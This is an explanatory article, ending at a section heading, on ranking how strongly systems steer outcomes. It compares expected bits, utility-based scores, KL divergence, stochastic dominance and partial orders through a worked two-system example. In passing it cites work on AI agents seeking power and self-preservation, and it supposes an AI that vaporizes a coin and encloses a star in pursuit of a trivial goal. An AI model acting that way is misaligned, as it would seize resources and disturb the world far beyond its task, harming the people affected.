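# Ranking how strongly a system steers outcomes using stochastic dominance and majorization

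## What is being compared: outcomes, defaults and partial orders

Stochastic dominance, majorization and Blackwell's order are mathematical methods for ranking uncertain prospects without reducing each one to a single number. Economists, mathematicians and statisticians developed them to compare such things as investments, income distributions and experiments. They also bear on the problem of comparing how strongly two systems steer the world. This problem belongs to agent foundations, a mostly theoretical field that tries to define agents, goals and optimization precisely. The usual approach is to give each system a score, such as a number of bits or an expected utility, which allows any two systems to be compared. The three orders rank only some pairs of systems.

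### Outcomes and the default

Comparing two systems starts with a list of what can happen. Each entry on the list is an *outcome*. The outcomes are mutually exclusive and together cover every case. The person comparing the systems decides how finely to divide them, so "the patient recovers" could be one outcome or a thousand more specific ones. Keeping the list finite simplifies the mathematics and leaves out little that matters philosophically.

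Two probability distributions over the list describe what a system does. The *achieved distribution* gives the probability of each outcome when the system acts. The *default distribution* gives the probabilities when the system is absent or does nothing, and serves as the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that reviews several proposed measures, uses similar inputs: a set of actions, beliefs about where each action leads, preferences over the outcomes, and a default. In the post, the default can be either beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts or beliefs about the outcome under some standard action. These can differ. For example, more people will swim if a lifeguard is asleep in the chair than if the chair is empty.

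Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, explains in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) that a baseline is needed because some systems move up or down a ranking by default. A gardener whose lawn stays green through a wet summer may have done nothing for it, and the achieved distribution alone can't show whether the gardener or the rain was responsible.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses the same pair of distributions. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting distribution over world states, a target function and an amount of optimizing power *k*, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0 the rule returns the starting distribution. As *k* grows without limit, probability concentrates where the target is large, and the expected value of the target approaches its maximum. This definition makes power a single number, which is convenient within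 one family of optimizers. But the paper also notes that probability can be concentrated in more than one way, and a *k* of 5 under one rule need not match a *k* of 5 under another.

### Moving the world up an ordering

The question of strength builds on an older idea from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which described a powerful intelligence as something that steers reality into regions higher in its preference ordering. To quantify this steering, an observer needs the ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes, which can be a plain count if the list of outcomes is finite. The resulting figure expresses how small a target the system hit, such as one outcome in a thousand or one in a million.

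Yudkowsky's May 2026 revision of the LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization* puts more emphasis on prediction. It is easier to predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game than to predict his next move, so it is useful to think of the game as heading for a target. For a ball rolling down a complicated mountain, the local slope is a better guide, because assuming that the ball wants to reach the bottom gives the wrong prediction if there is a pit in the way.

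Both texts describe how to score an outcome that has already happened. Scoring a system that brings about different outcomes with different probabilities is harder, and Yudkowsky treats that case separately in the 2008 essay. He suggests that one might speak of how optimized a plan itself is only if the observer knows the plan's probable consequences and has a utility function "rather than just a preference ordering".

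Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, uses an ordering of states to define optimization without requiring a mind. On the group's wiki, *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory (the sequence of states it passes through) goes up a given ordering, so a ball rolling into a valley qualifies. Another page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, notes that it is easy to tell whether a trajectory goes up the ordering but harder to tell which of two trajectories is optimizing more strongly. That comparison would typically require further structure, "like a probability measure, or even a utility function".

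Everything that follows starts from that remark, which fits Dovetail's list of measures. An ordering alone is enough to describe how far up the ordering a system moved and for how long. Adding probabilities makes it possible to count bits, and expected utility is needed only when part of the system is itself an optimizer. This is one group's view, and in *About this wiki* Altair labels the wiki's statements about optimization as opinion, in a field where few statements would win general agreement. *Defining optimization*, from the same wiki, says that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition yet. It also says the subject matters because the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their environment strongly.

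### Two systems

An example with two agents, adapted from a 2024 LessWrong post, illustrates the difficulty. There are four outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and by default they are equally likely.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| System A1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| System A2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

A1 achieves (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and A2 achieves (0, 0.99, 0, 0.01). Both work in the same environment and are compared with the same default, so their circumstances favor neither.

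A1 reaches the best outcome half the time, and A2 never does. But A2 lands in the upper half of the ranking 99 times in 100, while A1 does so only half the time. A2 also occasionally ends in the worst outcome, which A1 never does. None of these facts settles which of the two steers more strongly.

### A ranking is less than a utility function

A ranking orders outcomes from best to worst but does not show how much better one is than the next. A *utility function* adds that information by assigning a number to each outcome. A chooser with a utility function tries to maximize its expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

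Outcomes can be numbered so that better ones get higher numbers, but if the numbers record only the ranking, averaging them is not a reliable way to compare prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One prospect gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect looks better. But numbering the top outcome 10 instead of 5 would keep the same ranking and change the averages to 3 and 5, making the second prospect look better.

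A1 and A2 also change places when the numbers assigned to the outcomes change. If the outcomes are numbered 10, 9, 1 and 0 from best to worst, A1 averages 5.5 and A2 averages 8.91. Lowering the second outcome from 9 to 2 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same and leaves A1's average at 5.5, but A2's drops to 1.98. Evenly spaced numbers (3, 2, 1, 0) bring the two systems almost level, at 2 and 1.98, but even spacing is also an assumption about the outcomes, and the ranking doesn't support it.

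Decision theory uses choices between lotteries to get numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. At some chance of Cardiff, the person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its value is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed.

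Intuitively, the size of the gaps in value between outcomes seems to matter when measuring steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

In the comments under the same post, Altair distinguished optimization from agency. Altair uses "optimization" to mean a state moving up an ordering. An agent also has a utility function, because it has to pick among actions with uncertain results. In Altair's example, the states are ordered A < B < C < D < E, and a system starts in C. It can take a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Altair wrote that the only way to decide is to settle on a numerical measure of how much better E is than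 D, and so on down the list. Another commenter objected that nothing forces the system to decide, since it could mix the two options at random and still produce an action. That may be true of a system that only has to act, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know which gamble steers more strongly. Altair also mentioned working entirely in deterministic settings, with one trajectory and no probabilities to weigh, which largely explains why the ordering had seemed to be enough.

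### Partial orders

One option is to find the missing numbers. Another is to leave some pairs unranked, which a partial order allows.

Suppose someone choosing a flat cares about two things, the rent and the journey to work. The north flat costs 900 a month and is 40 minutes away. The south flat costs 1,200 and is 15 minutes away. One flat ranks above another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. By that rule, a flat at 1,300 and 20 minutes ranks below the south flat, however much a minute is worth. The north and south flats are *incomparable*, meaning the rule ranks neither above the other, because the north flat is cheaper but the south flat has the shorter journey.

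Incomparability differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but usually leaves incomparable options unranked. For example, taking 20 off the north flat's rent makes it better than it was before. If the north and south flats had been exactly equal, the discount would have put the north flat ahead. It doesn't, because the north flat is still 25 minutes farther out.

A *partial order* is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Everything ranks at least as high as itself, and if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. A strict definition also forbids ties between different things, and a ranking that permits them is called a preorder. The distinction matters little when comparing systems, so "partial order" can cover both here. An order is total when it ranks every pair and has no ties. The four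 outcomes in the example have a total order, but we still have to decide what sort of order to put on the distributions over them.

Philosophers disagree about whether gaps of this kind exist in values themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either, because a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Some philosophers say that the careers do compare, but we don't know how. John Broome and others attribute the apparent gap to vagueness in words like "better", and Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. This dispute doesn't affect the example of the flats, because the gap between north and south follows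 from the two-part rule once someone has adopted it. People can still argue about whether the rule was a good one, or whether it left out something, such as the worth of a minute, that would have closed the gap.

Decision theorists have a similar debate about *completeness*, the requirement that a person's preferences rank every pair of options. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, *Decision Theory* explains, completeness follows automatically, since a person must end up choosing something. But if they are judgments about what is better, many philosophers think people have no duty to form a judgment about everything. Comparing how strongly two systems steer looks more like judging than choosing, since nobody has to choose between A1 and A2.

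### Four ways to answer

A slide from the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, on utility theory, sets nearly the same puzzle as A1 and A2, with four ranked outcomes and two actions whose results are uncertain. It suggests either assigning values to the outcomes or having preferences over the lotteries themselves. In the classical theory these are nearly equivalent, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and meet some further conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of a utility function. Without completeness, the distributions can instead be partially ordered, so that the clear cases are ranked and the others are left unranked.

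The candidates differ in how much they assume about a system's goals. The most demanding give every system a number. Expected utility requires a full utility function, while *expected bits* requires only the ranking of outcomes and the default, and averages how improbable it would have been to do at least as well without the system. Stochastic dominance assumes only the ranking, or in its second-order form a numerical scale and a dislike of risk, and places one system above another only if every chooser who fits that description would agree. Majorization drops the ranking too and compares how tightly the systems concentrate probability, regardless of which outcomes receive it. Blackwell's order, as applied to steering, doesn't depend on which outcomes a system pursues, because it compares what each system could bring about by acting in different ways. This idea is closely related to power.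 *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses that term to cover self-preservation, resources and information, all of which help an agent pursue its goals, whatever they are.

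## The view that one number is enough

A single score lets an observer compare any two systems, since either one scores higher or they tie. It also lets the observer weigh A1's better chance of the best outcome against A2's better chance of ending in the upper half. If scores add up across tasks, the observer can rate a system on each task separately and total the results.

A1 and A2 come from *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (Bagiński, 2024), which uses them to argue that a score is unavoidable. Most interesting environments are uncertain in practice, so nearly every comparison would require assigning numbers to the outcomes. Bagiński therefore doubts that a purely ordinal concept of optimization is very useful. The argument is strong if every pair of systems must be ranked, but weaker if some pairs can be left unranked.

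### Counting bits

The best-known score takes Yudkowsky's 2008 figure for how small a target the system hit and converts it into bits:

bits(*x*) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Each extra bit halves the default chance of doing at least as well. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, reaching the best one scores 3 bits, because the chance of doing that well is 1/8. The second-best scores 2 bits and the worst scores none. At 20 bits, the chance is about one in a million, according to Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay *Optimization*. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable when the chances are very small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare.

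Ties between outcomes can lower the score. In one example, *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads. One head scores about 0.19 bits.

Yudkowsky also gave the measure a Bayesian interpretation in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The number of bits expresses how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, so a high score is evidence that one is present. A commenter objected that the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

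The formula scores a single result, but a system's results can vary. Another commenter on the same essay imagined a puzzle with eight states and a machine that always leaves it in the best one. One run earns 3 bits and two runs earn 6, although the machine hasn't become any stronger in between. The commenter suggested treating the bits from one run as the pressure exerted on that occasion, and the average over the machine's possible results as its power. That average is expected bits:

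expected bits = sum over all outcomes *x* of (achieved probability of *x*) × bits(*x*)

With four equally likely outcomes, the best scores 2 bits, the second 1, the third about 0.415 and the worst 0. A1 averages about 1.21 bits and A2 averages 0.99, so A1 ranks higher.

These four values behave exactly like utilities. The observer doesn't have to supply a utility function because the default probabilities already determine one. Bagiński describes this conversion as a way to get a value function out of an ordering. But the size of each gap depends only on those probabilities. Moving from the second outcome to the best is worth a full bit, and moving from the worst to the third is worth less than half a bit, even if the worst outcome is a death and the other three are degrees of comfort.

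Bits also add up across independent tasks, but only if a rival result must match the system on each task to count as "at least as good" overall. Suppose a system hits a one-in-four target on one task and a one-in-eight target on another. By default, the chance of doing at least that well on both is 1/32, so the total is 5 bits, or 2 plus 3. An overall ranking usually lets success on one task make up for failure on another, and then the sum no longer works. Two supposed advantages of a score, adding across tasks and allowing trade-offs between them, therefore conflict. For example, suppose the tasks are two coin flips, with heads as the goal each time. Scored separately, a head followed by a tail earns 1 bit and 0 bits. Ranked by the total number of heads, the pair earns about 0.415 bits, because three of the four possible sequences have at least one head.

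### How hard or how good

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, questioned the measure in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He found the definition not fully rigorous because it isn't clear what counts as a random try. He also objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that scores ten thousand bits higher than the best human one but is only very slightly better, and Armstrong didn't think such an AI would be one to fear.

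Some of the replies defended the measure on this point. One commenter wrote that if a solution is vastly harder to find and barely better, there isn't much room for optimization in that direction, and the score rightly separates difficulty from value. Another gave an example in which solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to get one of those, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The added gain is small because the problem is easy to solve almost perfectly, not because of a fault in the AI.

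This is a fair defense of bits as a measure of difficulty, but it doesn't address Armstrong's concern about danger, which depends on what the system achieves. Another exchange in the thread shows that difficulty can't be separated from value when results are uncertain. An investor who wants more dollars and one who wants a higher logarithm of dollars rank all definite results identically, but they can disagree about gambles such as A1 and A2.

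Commenters in the same thread also argued about effort. One complained that the measure gives the highest score to exhaustive search, which mindlessly tries every possibility. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has, so an AI that has a year to produce something and spends it searching without result scores zero. This works for a system in a particular setting, but it doesn't rate the algorithm itself, as the commenter wanted. Yudkowsky instead divided the measure by the resources used, which gives a measure of efficiency that he considered closer to intelligence.

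How small a target is also differs from how much thought it takes to hit. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only two outputs succeed, all ones and all zeros. In the second, the output must be a music file of a pleasant song, and a great many outputs succeed. The measure assigns 9,999,999 bits to the first task, more than to the song. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial because a person sees the solution at once, and that it really would be harder to solve by blind guessing. He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated notion, to be built out of optimization power.

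Another comment shows that the scale has a ceiling, because no system can score above the bits of its best outcome, which is 2 for A1 and A2. An AI whose only goal is to keep a particular coin from landing heads can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then encloses a star to power an endless search for proof that the coin is gone. Expected bits is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world a system will disturb while pursuing an easy goal.

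### Six conditions and what they force

Instead of proposing a formula and waiting for objections, one can list the properties a good score should have and see which formulas satisfy them. Claude Shannon's theory of information is the model for this approach. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, tried it for optimization, as a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Their score takes a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function, and they set six formal conditions:

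- **Continuity.** Small changes to the probabilities or utilities make only small changes to the score.
- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- **Invariance under translation.** So does adding the same number to every utility.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** A system that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
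- **Strict monotonicity.** Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- **Convex-linearity.** If a system behaves like one system with some probability and like another the rest of the time, its score is the corresponding weighted average of their scores.

A seventh condition was informal. The score should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular it shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

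The six formal conditions force exactly that repetition. The proof starts with convex-linearity. Any distribution is a mixture of certainties, such as a half chance of the best outcome and a half chance of the third, so its score must be the average of the scores for reaching each outcome with certainty, weighted by probability. The score of a distribution is therefore the expected value of a utility function. Here *v* denotes that function and *u* denotes the original utility function.

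Strict monotonicity then ties *v* to *u*. The averages of *v* and the averages of *u* must put every pair of distributions in the same order. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero and their unit, so *v* equals *a* × *u* + *b* for some positive *a*. Finally, the default must score zero, which fixes *b*. The result is

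score = *a* × (achieved expected utility − default expected utility)

The two invariance conditions require *a* to shrink when the utilities grow, so that the choice of unit cancels out. Continuity keeps *a* from jumping. Conversely, any formula of this shape with a suitable *a* meets all six conditions. The result excludes utility functions that rate every outcome the same. Shrinking the gaps in any other utility function leads smoothly to that case. By the scaling condition, the score would stay constant all the way and then have to drop to zero, which would violate continuity.

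One way to choose *a* is to divide by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A1 scores 0.167 and A2 scores 0.160. With utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, A1 scores 0.05 and A2 scores 0.391. With utilities of 10, 2, 1 and 0, A1 scores 0.225 and A2 scores −0.127, which means A2 has made things worse than the default.

Because the factor *a* can depend on the default and the utilities in complicated ways, and some clever choice of it might still be interesting, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result "moderately strong evidence" that the seven conditions can't all hold together. But the choice of *a* doesn't affect how two systems rank if they share a default and a utility function. They then share *a* as well, so the one with higher expected utility ranks higher.

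Strict monotonicity alone guarantees that ordering, so anyone who dislikes the result has reason to question that condition first, as a commenter under the post did. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to maximize income can either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery seems harder to pull off. A reply granted the point but offered the opposing intuition that perhaps only useful optimization should earn credit. Armstrong and his critics have the same disagreement about whether a score should measure difficulty or value.

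Yudkowsky's measure favors difficulty, so expected bits fails three of the six conditions. It satisfies both kinds of invariance and convex-linearity. It isn't continuous, because a small change in utility can create a tie. If the third outcome in the A1 and A2 example gradually improves until it is as good as the second, A2's score suddenly drops from 0.99 to 0.41. Doing nothing also doesn't score zero. The default averages 0.85 bits, so most of A2's score would be there without A2.

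Expected bits also violates strict monotonicity. *Optimisation Measures* gives a counterexample with three outcomes, equally likely by default, whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One system always reaches the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Another reaches the best and worst outcomes half the time each, so its expected utility is 2. Yet expected bits is 0.58 for the first system and 0.79 for the second.

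The obvious repair is to weight the default probabilities by utility. The weighted score is based on the share of the default's expected utility, measured up from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A1 gets 0.5 bits and A2 gets 0.26. But the score also depends on outcomes that never happen. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that adding an impossible outcome with a terrible utility can make the score arbitrarily small. Under their formula, however, adding one with a utility of −1,000 raises A2's score from 0.26 to 0.99, almost exactly its expected bits. This is just as awkward, because the terrible outcome makes the differences among all the others negligible, so the weighting fails to make the score reflect them, which was its purpose.

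An earlier suggestion of Altair's, adapted to two distributions, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. The result depends on where the utility scale puts zero. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A1 scores 0.33, but adding 10 to every utility lowers its score to 0.04.

### The least disturbance that would do

Scott Garrabrant, another agent foundations researcher, suggested a score that meets all six conditions except convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of how much a system disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would yield at least the system's expected utility.

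A system gets little credit for a large change if a much gentler change to the default would have done as well. The difference is wasted motion. When a system lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default. The post describes this as collateral damage. Measuring deliberate harm would need a different formula, based on the smallest disturbance needed to do at least as badly.

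A case with two outcomes, good and bad, that are equally likely by default shows why convex-linearity fails. Guaranteeing the good outcome takes 1 bit of divergence from the default, and doing nothing takes 0. A system that flips a fair coin to choose between these gets the good outcome three quarters of the time. Under convex-linearity, its divergence would be 0.5 bits, but it is only 0.19 bits because divergence grows slowly near the default and faster as the good outcome becomes certain.

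Without convex-linearity, there is no score for individual outcomes that averages out to the system's score. This is like having Shannon entropy, a property of a whole distribution, without the information carried by each event. An observer who sees a single run therefore has no score for how well the system did. Some people will accept that in exchange for the other five conditions. But for a given default and utility function, Garrabrant's score ranks systems exactly as expected utility does, because it too is strictly monotonic, and differs only in how far ahead it places one system of another.

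### Already the right concept, or the wrong one

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel end by questioning their project, suggesting that utility functions may already be the concept they were looking for. They reason that Shannon had to derive a measure of information because probability doesn't directly measure it, whereas utility does directly measure optimization. They also suggest that they may have put form over substance by following the analogy with information theory, and that a clear practical use would be a better guide. They thought the most promising direction was a condition for sequences of tasks, like Shannon's rule that the information in independent events adds up, but they hadn't worked out how to state it.

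They also list a possibility they credit to Altair, that the right concept may have nothing to do with utility functions. In a reply under the post, Altair took a middle position. He agreed that "utility function" names something real, but maintained that optimization needs only an ordering and that maximizing a utility function is one instance of it, with extra structure. The *Draft: Introduction to optimization* says more strongly that the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function".

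This works in the case the draft covers, where the system has reached a definite state. The observer can see which states rank lower and add up their default probability. The draft requires every pair of states to be ranked, since otherwise it would be unclear whether to credit the system for getting past a given state. Strength is then the difference in bits between where the system started and where it ended up. But A1 and A2 only give probabilities of end states, and averaging the bits over them brings back a utility function taken from the default probabilities. An ordering can still be enough to define optimization, as Altair argues, but it doesn't follow that averaging bits based on that ordering is a neutral way to measure how much optimization there is.

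### Three scores for A1 and A2

KL divergence can serve on its own as a score for how far a system moves the probabilities. It multiplies each outcome's achieved probability by the logarithm of the ratio of achieved to default probability, then sums the results. A1 scores 1.00 bits and A2 scores 1.92. A2 scores higher because it puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, and it would still score 1.92 if that outcome were the worst one.

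Garrabrant's score discards most of this movement because it counts only the smallest shift from the default that reaches the same expected utility. With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, A1 has an expected utility of 2. The smallest shift that reaches 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, from best outcome to worst. That shift is 0.148 bits, so the score discards about 85% of A1's movement. Reaching A2's expected utility of 1.98 takes 0.136 bits.

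KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. These figures measure the divergence of the new distribution from the default. *Optimisation Measures* puts the default first in its formula, which gives 0.150 and 0.138 instead, and A1 keeps its narrow lead. With plain KL divergence, putting the default first would give both systems a score of infinity, because both rule out some outcomes that the default allows, so the measure could not rank them.

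| Score | A1 | A2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bits | 1.21 | 0.99 | A1 |
| KL divergence from the default | 1.00 | 1.92 | A2 |
| Garrabrant's score, utilities 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.148 | 0.136 | A1 |
| Garrabrant's score, utilities 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0.009 | 0.636 | A2 |

In the third row, raising the second outcome's utility from 2 to 2.03 is enough to put A2 ahead of A1. All four rows use the same default, and changing it would also change the figures.

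One system wins in every row, but which one depends on the scale, and neither the ranking of the outcomes nor the two sets of probabilities favors one scale over another. An observer who knows the utilities can use them to settle the comparison. With only the ranking, an observer can still look for pairs of systems that every utility function consistent with it ranks the same way, but A1 and A2 are not such a pair.

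## The view that only the ranking of outcomes should count: stochastic dominance

A ranking alone gives an observer no numbers to average, but for each outcome, the observer can still compare how likely each system is to do at least that well. One system *first-order dominates* another if, for every outcome in the ranking, its probability of doing at least that well is equal or higher. Economists apply the same test to investments, where the outcomes are amounts of money.

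For A1, A2 and their shared default, the chances are as follows.

| Chance of doing at least as well as | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The last column is always 1, so four outcomes require three comparisons. A1 has the higher value at the top level, A2 at the second, and A1 again at the third, by 1 to 0.99. Neither system is at least as high as the other at every level, so they are incomparable.

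Comparing each system with the default is more informative. A1 is at least as likely as the default to reach each level, so it dominates the default, and no utility function consistent with the ranking can put it below the default. A2 doesn't dominate the default, because the best outcome happens a quarter of the time by default and never when A2 acts. That is why A2 came out worse than the default when the utilities were 10, 2, 1 and 0.

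### Why every utility function agrees

One system first-order dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the ranking. Mao, Wang and Zhao, in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, start from this property and define dominance as having at least as high an expected utility under every utility function in a given class.

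The proof rewrites expected utility as a sum over levels. Number the outcomes from 1 (best) to *n* (worst). Let *u*ₖ be the utility of outcome *k*, and let *T*ₖ be the system's chance of reaching outcome *k* or better. Then

expected utility = *u*ₙ + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)*T*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₃)*T*₂ + … + (*u*ₙ₋₁ − *u*ₙ)*T*ₙ₋₁

An outcome's utility equals the utility of the worst outcome plus all the gaps between neighboring outcomes from the worst up to that one. Expected utility is therefore the worst outcome's utility plus the sum of each gap times the probability of ending above it. With utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the gaps are 1, 8 and 1, so A2's expected utility is 1 × 0 + 8 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.99 = 8.91, as found earlier.

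If the utilities respect the ranking, the gaps are never negative, so a system with a higher or equal *T* at every level has a higher or equal sum, whatever the gaps are. Conversely, if a system has a lower *T* at some level *k*, then some utility function gives it a lower expected utility. One such function assigns 1 to outcomes at level *k* or better and 0 to the rest, which makes expected utility equal to *T*ₖ. This function treats many outcomes as ties, but adding small enough gaps between them restores the strict ranking without changing which system has the lower expected utility.

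If one system dominates another, we can also pair their runs, without changing either system's probabilities, so that the dominating system does at least as well in every pair. For example, we can pair runs where the default reaches the best or second outcome with runs where A1 reaches the best, and runs where the default reaches the third or worst outcome with runs where A1 reaches the third. This pairing preserves both systems' probabilities, and A1 never does worse than the default.

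This matching is a mathematical construction and doesn't show what would have happened on a particular occasion. A drug's results may dominate those of no treatment even if the drug harms some patients who would have recovered without it, as long as it helps enough others. First-order dominance compares how often each outcome occurs across runs, so two systems with the same frequencies tie even if they succeed on entirely different occasions.

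### The same order in bits

Expected bits also uses the ranking, but its score for each outcome depends on the default probabilities. Comparing systems under every default, rather than a single one, removes this dependence. One system first-order dominates another exactly when its expected bits are at least as high under every default that gives each outcome positive probability.

Let *D*ₖ be the default chance of reaching outcome *k* or better, so that outcome *k* scores −log₂ *D*ₖ bits. From the best outcome to the worst, *D*ₖ rises at every step and reaches 1, so the scores fall at every step and end at 0. Because better outcomes score higher, a system that stochastically dominates another must average at least as many bits.

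Conversely, any numbers *s*₁ > *s*₂ > … > *s*ₙ = 0 are the scores produced by some default. To construct it, let *D*ₖ = 2^(−*s*ₖ), then give the best outcome probability *D*₁ and each later outcome *k* probability *D*ₖ − *D*ₖ₋₁. These probabilities are all positive and sum to 1, and they produce exactly the chosen scores. Subtracting the worst outcome's utility turns any utility function that strictly respects the ranking into such a score, without changing any comparison. All defaults therefore agree on a comparison exactly when all those utility functions agree on it.

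The utilities that made A1 and A2 change places earlier can all be reproduced this way.

| Default, best to worst | Bits for each outcome | A1 averages | A2 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 1, 0.415, 0 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.498, 0.5 | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 8.91 |
| 0.001, 0.249, 0.25, 0.5 | 10, 2, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 1.98 |

In the middle row, the top two outcomes are both so rare by default that reaching either is impressive, and A2 reaches one of them almost every time. In the last row, only the best outcome is rare by default, and A2 never reaches it.

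Someone who favors expected bits can reply that a real environment has only one default, so there is no reason to consider others. That reply is fair when measuring how improbable the results would have been without the system, but less convincing when judging which system did better by the ranking, because the default determines only how rare each outcome is.

Expected bits never contradicts first-order dominance, but KL divergence can. If four outcomes are equally likely when a system does nothing, a system that always produces the worst one scores 2 bits of divergence. Doing nothing scores 0, even though it dominates always producing the worst outcome.

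### Outcomes that are only partly ranked

So far every pair of outcomes has had a ranking, unlike the two flats described earlier, where the north flat was cheaper and the south flat had the shorter journey. Suppose there are also a dream flat that beats both on rent and journey, and a poor flat that loses to both. One relocation service finds its clients the dream flat half the time and the poor flat the other half. A rival finds the north flat half the time and the south flat the other half.

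Checking each flat in turn is misleading here. The first service has a 0.5 chance of doing at least as well as the dream flat, and its rival has no chance. Both have a 0.5 chance of doing at least as well as the north flat, and the same chance for the south flat, because neither of those two flats counts as at least as good as the other. The first service therefore seems to be ahead. But a client who would be content with any flat but the poor one is satisfied half the time by the first service and every time by its rival.

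The remedy is to check every *upper set*, which is a group of outcomes that contains everything ranked above any of its members. The dream, north and south flats together form the upper set that the flat-by-flat check missed. First-order dominance for partly ranked outcomes requires one system to be at least as likely as the other to land in each upper set. The two services are incomparable by this test. When the ranking is complete, the upper sets are the levels, and the test reduces to the original one.

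The earlier proof also works for a partial ranking, with little change. For any utility function that respects the ranking, the outcomes with utility at or above a given number form an upper set. Expected utility is again a sum of gaps between utility values, each multiplied by a probability, but the probabilities are now those of upper sets instead of levels. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) states the full result that three conditions are equivalent: dominance on upper sets, a higher or equal average for every function that respects the ranking, and a matching in which one side always does at least as well.

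The result that the matching exists is usually called Strassen's theorem, after a 1965 paper, and *Determinantal Processes and Stochastic Domination* (2020) includes a version for finite lists. According to *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019), this credit is slightly misleading because Strassen mentions the result only briefly, as a possible application of a more general theorem.

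The link with bits also holds if an outcome's score counts only the default probability of outcomes that are definitely at least as good. With all four flats equally likely by default, both services average exactly 1 bit. If the default probabilities are instead 0.1 each for the dream and poor flats and 0.4 each for north and south, the first service averages 1.66 bits. If they are 0.4 each for the dream and poor flats and 0.1 each for north and south, it averages 0.66. Its rival averages 1 bit in both cases.

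In general, suppose one system is less likely than another to land in some upper set. A default can make every outcome in that set extremely rare and spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes. Landing in the set is then worth many bits, and landing elsewhere is worth few. If the set is rare enough, the system that lands there less often gets the lower score.

### Adding a scale and a dislike of risk

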